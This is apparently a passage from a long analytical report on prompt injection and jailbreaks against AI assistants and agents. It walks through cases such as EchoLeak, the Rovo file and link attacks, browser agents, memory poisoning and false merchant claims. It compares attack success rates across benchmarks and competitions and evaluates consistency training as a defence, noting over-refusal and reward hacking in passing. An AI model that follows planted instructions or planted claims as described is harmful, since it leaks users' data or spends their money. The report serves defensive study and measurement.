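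EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use, but there were similar demonstrations before it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product, Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. A hostile email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step.

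Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an untrusted email makes a model use trusted data. Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term, because models have never been able to account for where their tokens came from. That explanation seems sufficient, but Aim's term describes something a guard could look for, since an email from outside the company has no obvious reason to refer to the most sensitive document in somebody else's conversation.

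A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data came from the service's computers rather than the victim's, so the victim's company might have had no record of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's workplace software, which includes Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for shared documents. In 2026, two security companies separately found ways to make Rovo send out private data.

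| | Hostile file | Hostile link |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | PromptArmor | Varonis |
| What the victim does | Uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tasks | Clicks a link while signed in |
| What left in the demonstration | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | A private access key stored in Confluence |
| Atlassian's response | Opened a case in May, with no confirmed fix by 8 August | Fixed it on 8 July |

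In the file attack, Rovo searched for the tasks as asked, added what it found to the attacker's web address and opened that address. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* attributes the theft to the tool that opens web pages, which didn't check whether Rovo had built the address. Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't prevent the theft, because Rovo could still open addresses. A user who came back to the conversation would see the suggested changes to the tasks but no sign of the theft.

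PromptArmor calls this attack zero-click too. The Hacker News (2026) disputes the label because the victim has to upload the file and make a request. It matters more that Rovo sent the data without first requesting approval.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes the link attack, in which the link opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already filled in. Rovo treated them as the user's own request. The software had presented the attacker's words as Maria's, so even a model that never followed instructions in emails or other documents would have been vulnerable, and the remedy was to change the software.

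Both attacks could reach only data the signed-in user was allowed to see, but that can be a lot because companies can connect Rovo to other services such as Outlook and SharePoint. Neither security company reported that its technique had been used against a real organisation. Willison (2025) had already warned about an earlier Atlassian tool that met all three of his conditions, and recommended that a person approve any reply an attacker might see before the tool posted it.

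### Browsers that read every site

A web browser's same-origin policy stops one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent that operates the browser can get around this policy because it can read both sites. In tests at the University of Washington, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites in four of seven AI browsers (Darinor, *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent*, 2026). The findings were reported in July (Priyadarshini, *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, 2026), but the researchers ran the tests in January and February, so current versions may behave differently.

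If Maria used a browser like this, text on a recipe page could make the agent open her webmail. The recipe site itself would still have no access to her email, but the agent would fetch the data, so the same-origin policy would protect her only if the agent resisted the injection.

Another July finding, from the security company Manifold, involved no injected text. Any other extension in a user's browser could fake a click on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and start one of its nine built-in tasks. The assistant would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents this as one of four attacks with the same underlying flaw, but the flaw here was that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a click was real. As with the link to Rovo, better recognition of hostile text would not have prevented the attack.

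Attackers have planted text for agents on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns, both found by the security company Zscaler. They were aimed at gaining money or trust rather than data. One site posed as software documentation and told agents to buy a worthless $3 licence key. When Zscaler sent its own agent to the site with 26 different models, four of them paid.

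### Instructions that wait in memory

Many agents keep notes between conversations, so an attacker who changes a note can cause a theft later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a threat model by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and trusts it weeks later in an unrelated task. A threat model explains how an attack would work, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

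Suppose Maria's assistant reads a page containing a false statement that her company's accountants have a new email address, and saves the address. Three weeks later, she asks it to send the accountants the sales figures. It finds the file, looks up the address and sends the email. These are the legitimate steps she would expect, but the address is the attacker's. If the assistant asks her to approve an email to "the accountants", she will probably say yes.

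Willison's three conditions still hold, but not all in the same conversation. The assistant read the untrusted page in the first conversation and handled the private data in the second. A guard that checked only the second would find a request from Maria and a note the assistant wrote, but no text from an outsider.

A saved plan has the same weakness. If an agent keeps a list of remaining steps and hostile text adds one, the agent will later read that step as part of its own plan. Deleting the original email won't remove the added step.

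*The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on agents' memory, uses EchoLeak as a case study. The hostile email could sit in the mailbox until a question led the agent to retrieve it, so a searchable inbox can serve an attacker much as an agent's memory can. However, EchoLeak didn't alter any stored notes, and the stolen data left in a single answer.

### False claims and payment details

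Hostile text can work without containing an instruction. Louck and colleagues tested this on the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google system for agents that shop on someone's behalf. The protocol uses digital signatures to show that nobody has altered the customer's goal, the cart or the payment, but it doesn't record why the agent chose a product. According to its documentation, preventing prompt injection is "infeasible", and the protocol is meant to limit the damage instead.

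The researchers ran the protocol's sample software with 51 fictional customers and planted text in a merchant's product descriptions. They tried three attacks on small Gemini models of the kind the sample software uses.

| What the planted text did | Success rate | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| Instructed the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item | 56% | 50 |
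| Falsely claimed, for example, that the cheaper product was no longer available | 73% | 90 |

Only the attack on payment methods involves restricted data. It counted as a success if the agent received another customer's details, such as a card's brand and last four digits. This falls short of exfiltration, because the agent still had to pass the details on. The lookup happens before there is a cart, so the protocol's checks on carts and payments can't catch it. The protocol's vendor accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix.

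The false claim is harder to defend against because it contains no instruction that a model could be trained to ignore. The agent also has to believe most of what merchants write in order to shop. A human assistant who read that a product had been discontinued might well choose its successor too, though a careful one would check the claim or at least mention the higher price. Claude Opus 5 acted somewhat like the careful assistant, and the false claims changed its choice in only about 1% of trials.

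The results for individual models suggest that obeying planted instructions and believing planted claims are separate weaknesses. The table combines two of the study's tests. The payment test had only 20 trials per model, but the differences are large.

| Model | Looked up another customer's payment methods | Chose the dearer product after a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95% | 73% |
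| Claude 3 Haiku | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5% | 67% |

Gemma almost never followed the instruction but usually believed the claim, and Claude 3 Haiku did the opposite. The stakes may explain part of the difference, since a model could reasonably be more careful with someone else's card than with a choice between two products. Either way, a model's resistance to planted instructions does not reliably predict whether it will check a planted claim.

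The second campaign Zscaler described, a fake copy of a cryptocurrency website, also relied on false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the copy legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, no model was fooled. The two models had lacked information that rewording the page wouldn't have provided.

### How much does the attacker's wording matter?

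An attacker's wording can affect whether the agent finds the text, whether a filter lets it through and whether the model acts on it. The chance of a theft is the product

P(theft) = P(found) × P(passes the filter) × P(model acts) × P(data gets out),

where each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. As with jailbroken robots, a wording that helps at one stage can hurt at another. A politer email might get past the filter more often but be less likely to make the model act.

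Search systems can be very sensitive to wording. Many compare texts by converting their meaning into numbers, as PlanU does. Ravia reports that small changes to a text's characters could lower its similarity to the original to 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. Two phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science, scored higher than that. A language model would probably still understand the altered text. EchoLeak, however, used a simpler method to get its email retrieved.

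Filters are also sensitive to wording. In EchoLeak, addressing the instructions to a person was enough to get them past Microsoft's classifier. Louck and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite hostile product descriptions to get them past a scanner without changing their purpose. This worked for 79% of the instructions to change a cart and 17% of the instructions to look up payment details.

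The evidence about the models themselves is mixed. Over three rounds, the researchers revised the text of the two attacks that used instructions. According to the paper, they changed only the wording.

| Round | Looked up another customer's payment methods | Changed the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 14% |
| 2 | 60% | 34% |
| 3 | 90% | 56% |

With 50 scenarios per round, a rise from 32% to 90% is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the rewordings may not all have kept the same meaning. The scenarios differ in the excuse they give for the lookup, such as a compliance rule or a support request, so the later rounds may have had better excuses as well as better phrasing. The restyling experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell is better evidence that form alone matters, because it kept the meaning the same.

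False claims seem to depend less on exact wording. Louck and colleagues report that false claims changed the agent's choice in 81.1% of trials across ten languages, with rates of 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese, 80.6% in English and 44.4% in Russian. Because the attack still works in Japanese, it can't depend much on a particular English phrase. Russian is a large exception, but its low rate may be partly a scoring problem, since the researchers' program missed some successes in languages other than English.

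They also conclude that the attack still works when paraphrased, "though not on every model". The evidence for this is weaker. They report average success rates for two models, 73% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 30% for Claude 3 Haiku, across 16 ways of framing the claim and 15 types of product. An average of 73% could mean that all the framings work about equally well, or that some always work and others rarely do.

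A smaller test on Google's consumer assistant measured the effect of each injected sentence separately. A false statement about stock changed the assistant's recommendation in 7 of 12 trials. A statement that the cheaper product was too small changed it in 11, and two other statements changed it in all 12. On a page without these statements, the recommendation never changed. However, the four sentences make different claims, so the results are better evidence of which reasons sway the assistant than of how phrasing affects it.

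Where the text appeared mattered more than any of these differences. The assistant rejected the strongest sentence in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat as the user, but acted on the same sentence in all 12 trials when it read it on a web page.

Phrasing therefore matters most when an attack has to pass a filter or get a model to follow an instruction, and less when the model only has to accept a false claim. A test with only one wording per attack could seriously underestimate the risk from planted instructions. For false claims, it would be more useful to vary the claim and whether the agent can check it. Louck and colleagues wrote their own 1,544 test scenarios because existing tests, such as AgentDojo, cover general tool use rather than signed payments.

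## How is resistance to manipulation measured?

Developers usually publish a system card, a document of test results, when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports attack success rates from 0% to 95%. The 0% comes from attacks on a browser agent with all its safeguards on. The 95% is the share of coding scenarios in which a purpose-built attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts. A success rate depends on the attacker's goal, how many attempts are allowed, whether the attacker adapts, which safeguards are on, and who or what decides whether an attack worked.

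### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of making Maria's assistant send out the sales figures. If the attempts are independent, an outsider who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634.

So a 1% success rate for single attempts can make a model seem much safer than it is. Extrapolating from that rate can also mislead. Suppose the 1% is an average over many tasks, where half have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have succeeded on about 87% of the vulnerable tasks, or 43% of all tasks. Further attempts can't raise the overall figure above 50%.

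When some tasks are easier to attack than others and the attacker doesn't improve between attempts, the true figure is lower than the formula predicts. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did, so we can compare the formula with real results.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
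|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with injection detectors | 2.05% | 200 | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a desktop | 0.18% | 200 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

The formula predicts too many in every row because successes cluster in particular scenarios. In the desktop test, all five successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 came from a single scenario. Only two attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but they came from different scenarios, so it looks safer than Opus 5 when counting successful attempts and less safe when counting scenarios with a success. With so few successes, neither ranking is strong evidence.

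An older model shows the same levelling off. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that attacks would succeed in nearly every scenario within 30 attempts. The rates after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so three scenarios apparently resisted every attempt even without safeguards.

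Attempts on different people may not be independent either. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. Suppose the average success rate is 0.1%. If success depends on chance in each run, about one of the thousand assistants will leak something. If it depends entirely on the wording, one wording in a thousand will work on every assistant and the rest on none. The average is the same, but in the second case an attacker who can practise on a copy of the assistant can find a wording that works before sending any emails.

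### A stronger attacker

The security company Gray Swan makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves with training. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios. The company later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models that reasoned before acting. The last column gives the results when the models were also protected by probes, detectors that inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

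| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5's score rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios when the attacker was stronger. It had looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker, but looked considerably less resistant against the stronger one. A low score against one attacker is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist another.

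Probes can look like a large improvement or a negligible one, depending on the measure used. They cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes.

The figures for Fable 5.1 also mostly describe a different model. When Anthropic's cyber-security and biology filters flag a request, an older model answers it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. This implies that nearly 90% of the attacks Opus 4.8 handled succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. It may be very resistant, but it only received requests that the filters hadn't flagged, and those could have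 been easier to resist.

Anthropic considers the test very generous to attackers, since they practise on the exact scenarios in the test and get 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is fair when the target is one company's private system, but less persuasive for a popular product that an attacker can subscribe to and practise on.

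### Public competitions

In competitions, people look for weaknesses and may try things an automated attacker wouldn't. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition where almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The paper groups attacks by their outcome and by whether the attacker addressed the model directly or planted text in material the model read. The table shows success rates as percentages.

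| Outcome | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| Prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| All outcomes | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Breaches of confidentiality were almost four times as common with indirect attacks. Not all of them would count as exfiltration, because a model can also reveal restricted data to the person it is talking to.

The published success rate for all attacks together is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The two figures are presumably based on different ways of counting attempts, so comparing percentages from different competitions requires checking what each is a percentage of.

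The researchers also replayed a subset of the attacks. Within ten queries, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. Extrapolating from a 12.7% chance of success per attempt, with attempts treated as independent, gives only a 74% chance of at least one success in ten. That estimate was too low this time, probably because the replayed attacks were better than the average entry.

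*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which participants looked for attacks that redirected an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) worked. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

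The scenarios, models and rules all changed between 2025 and 2026, so the similar success rates per attempt, 3.4% and 3.2%, don't show a lack of progress. These rates also don't measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed eventually, because competitors explore, give up, copy what works and submit near-duplicates.

The rules of a test also affect its results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of twelve published defences, included a competition with a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. That encourages people to look for short attacks, which needn't be the most reliable or the best hidden. A human competitor's attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while an automated attack had to achieve only the attacker's. Because the people had to meet a stricter standard,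 an equal success rate would mean they had done better.

### Comparing current models

Gray Swan and its partners, who include the British and American government institutes that test AI, turned attacks entered in competitions into a fixed benchmark. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because attackers tailor their entries to the models they are attacking.

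The table puts some of those results next to Anthropic's other tests. "Off" means that safeguards specific to prompt injection were not running, though the cyber-security and biology filters were.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Injection safeguards | Attacker succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Off | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
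| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Off | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Any in the public service | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browsing | 10 | Off | 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browsing | 10 | On | 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Operating a desktop | 200 | On | 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | On | 36 of 40 scenarios |

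Most of the other developers' models on the benchmark had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts, so the Claude models did much better on these attacks. The benchmark covers private data sent to outsiders, destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments. Maria's employer therefore can't tell from the totals how often an attack would obtain the sales figures.

The browsing test found no vulnerable scenarios, which is encouraging but limited evidence of resistance. If 2.7% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 110 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Anthropic's testers also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the safeguards.

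OpenAI used a different test. In October it reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks on its hierarchy of instructions and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If these scores are shares of attempts, indirect attacks worked 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. If every task were equally vulnerable, ten independent attempts would have a 25% chance of at least one success. If attacks always worked on a few tasks and never on the rest, the chance would stay at 2.87% however many attempts were made. We can't tell from the score alone which case is closer to the truth.

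PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also tests models from many developers on the same office-style tasks. It inserts attacks based on ones the company has found in real products, with goals that include data theft and ransomware. All the models ran at medium effort.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
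| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Every percentage on the leaderboard matches a whole number out of 210, so the two Gemini 4 models seem to differ by only four successful attacks. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is not due to chance. The leaderboard is labeled "k=5", which could mean an average over five runs or at least one success in five. An attack with a 2% chance of success per run would score 2% under the first definition and 9.6% under the second.

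PromptArmor's leaderboard ranks two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra above the Claude models, whereas Anthropic's card ranks Claude first. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different attacks and tasks and mostly different model versions. Both companies have an interest in the results, since Anthropic sells the Claude models and PromptArmor sells protection to companies that use AI models. I would treat the leaderboard as a reason to test a model further, not as a basis for buying one.

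Changing one thing at a time would make comparisons like these easier to interpret. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents a method that isolates variables and uses adaptive attacks, from a study of 14 models. Anthropic's coding results come fairly close to isolating variables, because only the attacker changes between the first two columns and only the probes change between the last two.

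### Who decides that an attack worked?

A program can usually check whether an attempt at data theft succeeded. For example, a tester could put an invented account number in the sales file, run a server at the outsider's address and look for the number in the server's records. Testers learn more if they record separately whether the assistant opened the file, whether it tried to send the contents and whether they arrived. If a safeguard blocks the email, the company keeps its data even though the assistant followed the outsider's instructions.

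A language model that graded only the assistant's final message would miss all of this. A program that searches for the exact number also finds nothing if the assistant writes that sales fell by a tenth, or encodes the account number before sending it. In those cases, a person or a model has to read what the assistant sent.

Jailbreaks of chatbots are harder to score because the outcome to be judged is the text itself. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of answers. All six assess whether an answer fulfils a harmful request, but they define success differently. JailbreakRadar can accept an incomplete or fictional answer if it helps with the request, while JailMeter checks whether the answer is complete enough.

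The best judge, JADES, splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 92.3% of a set of 400 answers that included refusals, and on 95.2% of a harder set of 330 without refusals. JailbreakBench, which uses a model to give a single overall verdict, matched on 85.5% of the harder set.

That set contained 73 successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply the following counts.

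| Judge | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

The overall rates are close because wrongly flagged answers partly offset missed ones. They would differ much more if successes were rare. If only 1% of answers were really harmful and the judges' error rates stayed the same, the reported success rate would be 4.8% with JADES and 12.3% with JailbreakBench. The errors would probably be smaller in practice, because plain refusals are easier to recognise than the answers in this set. But few attacks on a well-defended model really succeed, so false successes can easily outnumber real ones.

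A judge's errors matter more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts on each request will appear to succeed on 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. So it matters that Hughes and colleagues checked their apparent successes by hand.

Mu's comparison also has weaknesses. The answers are in English and come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. The human labels are not perfectly consistent, and Mu counted partial successes as full successes on the set that labelled them separately. One of the two sets came from the creators of JADES and the other from the creators of JailMeter, so each set could have favoured its creators' judge. However, JADES also came first on the set from JailMeter's creators.

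### The average wording and the worst one

As with jailbreaks, an attacker who plants text needs only one wording that works, so an average over typical wordings is a poor guide to the risk.

An assistant can leak data and still get a good PromptSensiScore, which averages how much its behavior differs between pairs of wordings. Suppose one wording out of 1,000 always makes an assistant leak the sales figures, and the other 999 never do. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs differ, so the score would be 0.002, far below the 0.1 that Zhuo and colleagues treat as high robustness. An assistant that leaked the figures with all 1,000 wordings would score 0, the best possible score, because its behavior would never change.

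Reporting the worst wording in the sample, as Cao and colleagues do, helps only if the sample includes the kind of text an attacker would write. Even a deliberate search finds only the worst wording that the attacker used in the test could reach in the attempts allowed, and there may be a worse one. In the February results for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. Seven months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 5, with and without probes.

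## Do defences against one weakness help with the other?

Researchers could test whether jailbreaks, prompt injection and sensitivity to wording share a cause by protecting a model against one of them and then measuring all three. Studies of the main defences have mostly measured only the problem each defence was built for, so most of the evidence about how a defence against one problem affects the others is indirect.

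| Defence | How it works | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | The model learns to answer a disguised request as it answers the plain one | Jailbreaks and users' mistaken opinions |
| Training on many phrasings | The model practises each task in several wordings | Ordinary rewording |
| Filters and training on attacks | Software looks for hostile text, or the model learns from known attacks | Jailbreaks and injections |
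| Planning with a solver | The model describes the problem and other software finds the plan | Planning problems, including renamed ones |
| Separation by design | The system limits what untrusted text can change and where data can go | Injections |

### Teaching a model to ignore a disguise

Many jailbreaks wrap a forbidden request in other text, such as a role for the model to play. The model would refuse the plain request but answers the wrapped one. Consistency training uses the model's own refusal to correct this. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a method with three steps:

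1. Give the model a plain harmful request and record its refusal.
2. Wrap the request in a jailbreak, and keep the pair only if the model answers the wrapped version.
3. Train the model to respond to the wrapped version with the refusal it gave to the plain one.

Nobody has to write the target answers by hand, and a developer who changes the rules can generate new ones. The researchers ended up with 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They also tried training the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of its answers. This method penalises the squared difference between the model's activations for the wrapped request and the original model's activations for the plain one, over the text at the end that both prompts share.

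The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Jailbreaks that worked (ClearHarm) | Jailbreaks that worked (WildguardTest) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
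| Match the answers | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Match the internal numbers | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

Matching the answers stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but Gemini also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which resemble jailbreaks in style. Gemini probably learned in part to treat wrapping as a sign of danger, because the right response to every wrapped request in training was a refusal. If it had only learned to ignore the wrapping, it would still have answered the harmless requests.

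The size of this side effect is uncertain. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 requests, and the automatic judge's refusal labels matched the researchers' on just 79% of a sample chosen to be difficult. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless lookalikes to the training data would reduce unnecessary refusals, but they didn't try it.

The jailbreak training may also have lowered Gemini's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Gemini scored 85.4% after the training, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in a different part of the paper. If the researchers ran the test the same way both times, the training lowered the score by about five points. The two Gemma 3 models showed no such drop.

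The same methods also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Sycophancy is closer to ordinary prompt sensitivity than jailbreaking is, since "I think it's B" shouldn't change the answer to a factual question. After training to match answers, Gemma 3 27B resisted the wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%. But the researchers trained separate models for sycophancy and for jailbreaks, so their results show that one technique can reduce both problems, but not that training against one also reduces the other.

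Liu and Chu suggested that models are sensitive to wording because they represent paraphrases too differently. One experiment by Irpan and colleagues is consistent with this. When they copied the internal numbers for the plain question into a small model's processing of the biased one, the model resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%. But when they trained Gemma 3 4B to answer both prompts the same way, it became less sycophantic while its representations of the two prompts moved further apart. A model can apparently learn to answer two prompts consistently without representing them more alike.

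### Correcting the model's current mistakes

The answers recorded in step 1 stay fixed while the model changes, so it may learn to reproduce those texts without learning the general lesson. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model practise on its own current answers instead. A "student" receives the disguised request and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model, the "teacher", sees the plain request and works out how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. For each token, the training signal is

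δ = log p(token | disguised request, student) − log p(token | plain request, teacher).

Suppose the disguise gives the student a 60% chance of opening with "Sure", while the teacher has a 1% chance. Then δ is log(0.60/0.01), about 4.1, and training sharply lowers the student's probability of using that word. If the student has a 30% chance of opening with "Sorry" and the teacher has a 90% chance, δ is about −1.1 and training raises the student's probability. When the two probabilities are equal, δ is zero and no correction is needed.

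The researchers trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them, then tested the models on 100 other requests. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, the older and newer methods did about equally well. Attacks that had worked on 32% to 38% of requests worked on at most 4% after training.

Then they trained a separate attacker against each model, rewarding it for getting harmful answers. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests against the untrained models. Against models trained with the older method, it succeeded on 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B. With the newer method, those rates were 0% and 1%. The two methods were about equal on the third model, gpt-oss-20b. With 100 requests, the difference between 12% and 0% is convincing, but the difference between 4% and 1% could be chance.

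Han and colleagues give three incompatible averages for attacks against the older method: an 87% failure rate, an 87% success rate and a 5% success rate. Only the last fits the results for the individual models, so the newer method's security advantage is modest.

The newer method's advantage in preserving other abilities looks much larger. After jailbreak training with the older method, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the newer method preserved a substantial part of its ability. But the comparison was uneven, because the older method used a learning rate ten times as high, so each update could change the model much more, and it went through gpt-oss-20b's examples nine times. Irpan and colleagues went through their examples once and saw no comparable collapse, so some of the damage probably came from overtraining.

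Both methods depend on the model giving a good answer to the plain prompt. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models deliberately given bad habits. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task, but it made sycophancy worse. Irpan and colleagues had warned that a model could become consistently unsafe, so they kept only requests that it had originally refused.

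*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* applies consistency training to threats beyond disguised requests, including attacks that use personas. Park and colleagues had found that personas can make jailbreaks more successful.

Injected text is a harder case, which neither Irpan and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested. An assistant should sometimes follow instructions in an email, so the training examples would have to teach it whose instructions to follow in each situation. Just pairing a text with a copy that contains an added instruction wouldn't teach it this.

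### Practising many phrasings

Training can also target ordinary rewording directly, most obviously by giving the model each task in several phrasings. Sadrieh found that these phrasings partly work against each other. During training, a small increase or decrease is calculated from each example for each of the model's adjustable numbers. On a small Llama model, at least two phrasings of the same examples gave changes in opposite directions for 57% of those numbers, and averaging the changes across phrasings made them about a fifth smaller.

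Sadrieh's main remedy, Prompt-TIES, has three steps:

1. For each phrasing, drop the smallest 20% of the suggested changes.
2. For each adjustable number, add up the suggestions that remain and see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the suggestions that have the same sign as the total.

If three phrasings suggest +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is about +1.3. Prompt-TIES discards the −1 and uses +2.5.

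Sadrieh trained four models on 48 sets of tasks and tested them on 11 others. Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved how much the score on a single example varied between phrasings on the two small models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. However, Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the cause could be the training technique rather than the model size.

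The thesis also tested a consistency penalty, which punishes a model for giving different probabilities to the same answer under different phrasings. It worked better than the other methods on one Llama model but did badly on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made the probabilities agree for familiar tasks and phrasings, but not for new ones. Since this agreement didn't reliably extend even to other harmless tasks, there is little reason to expect it to extend to jailbreaks.

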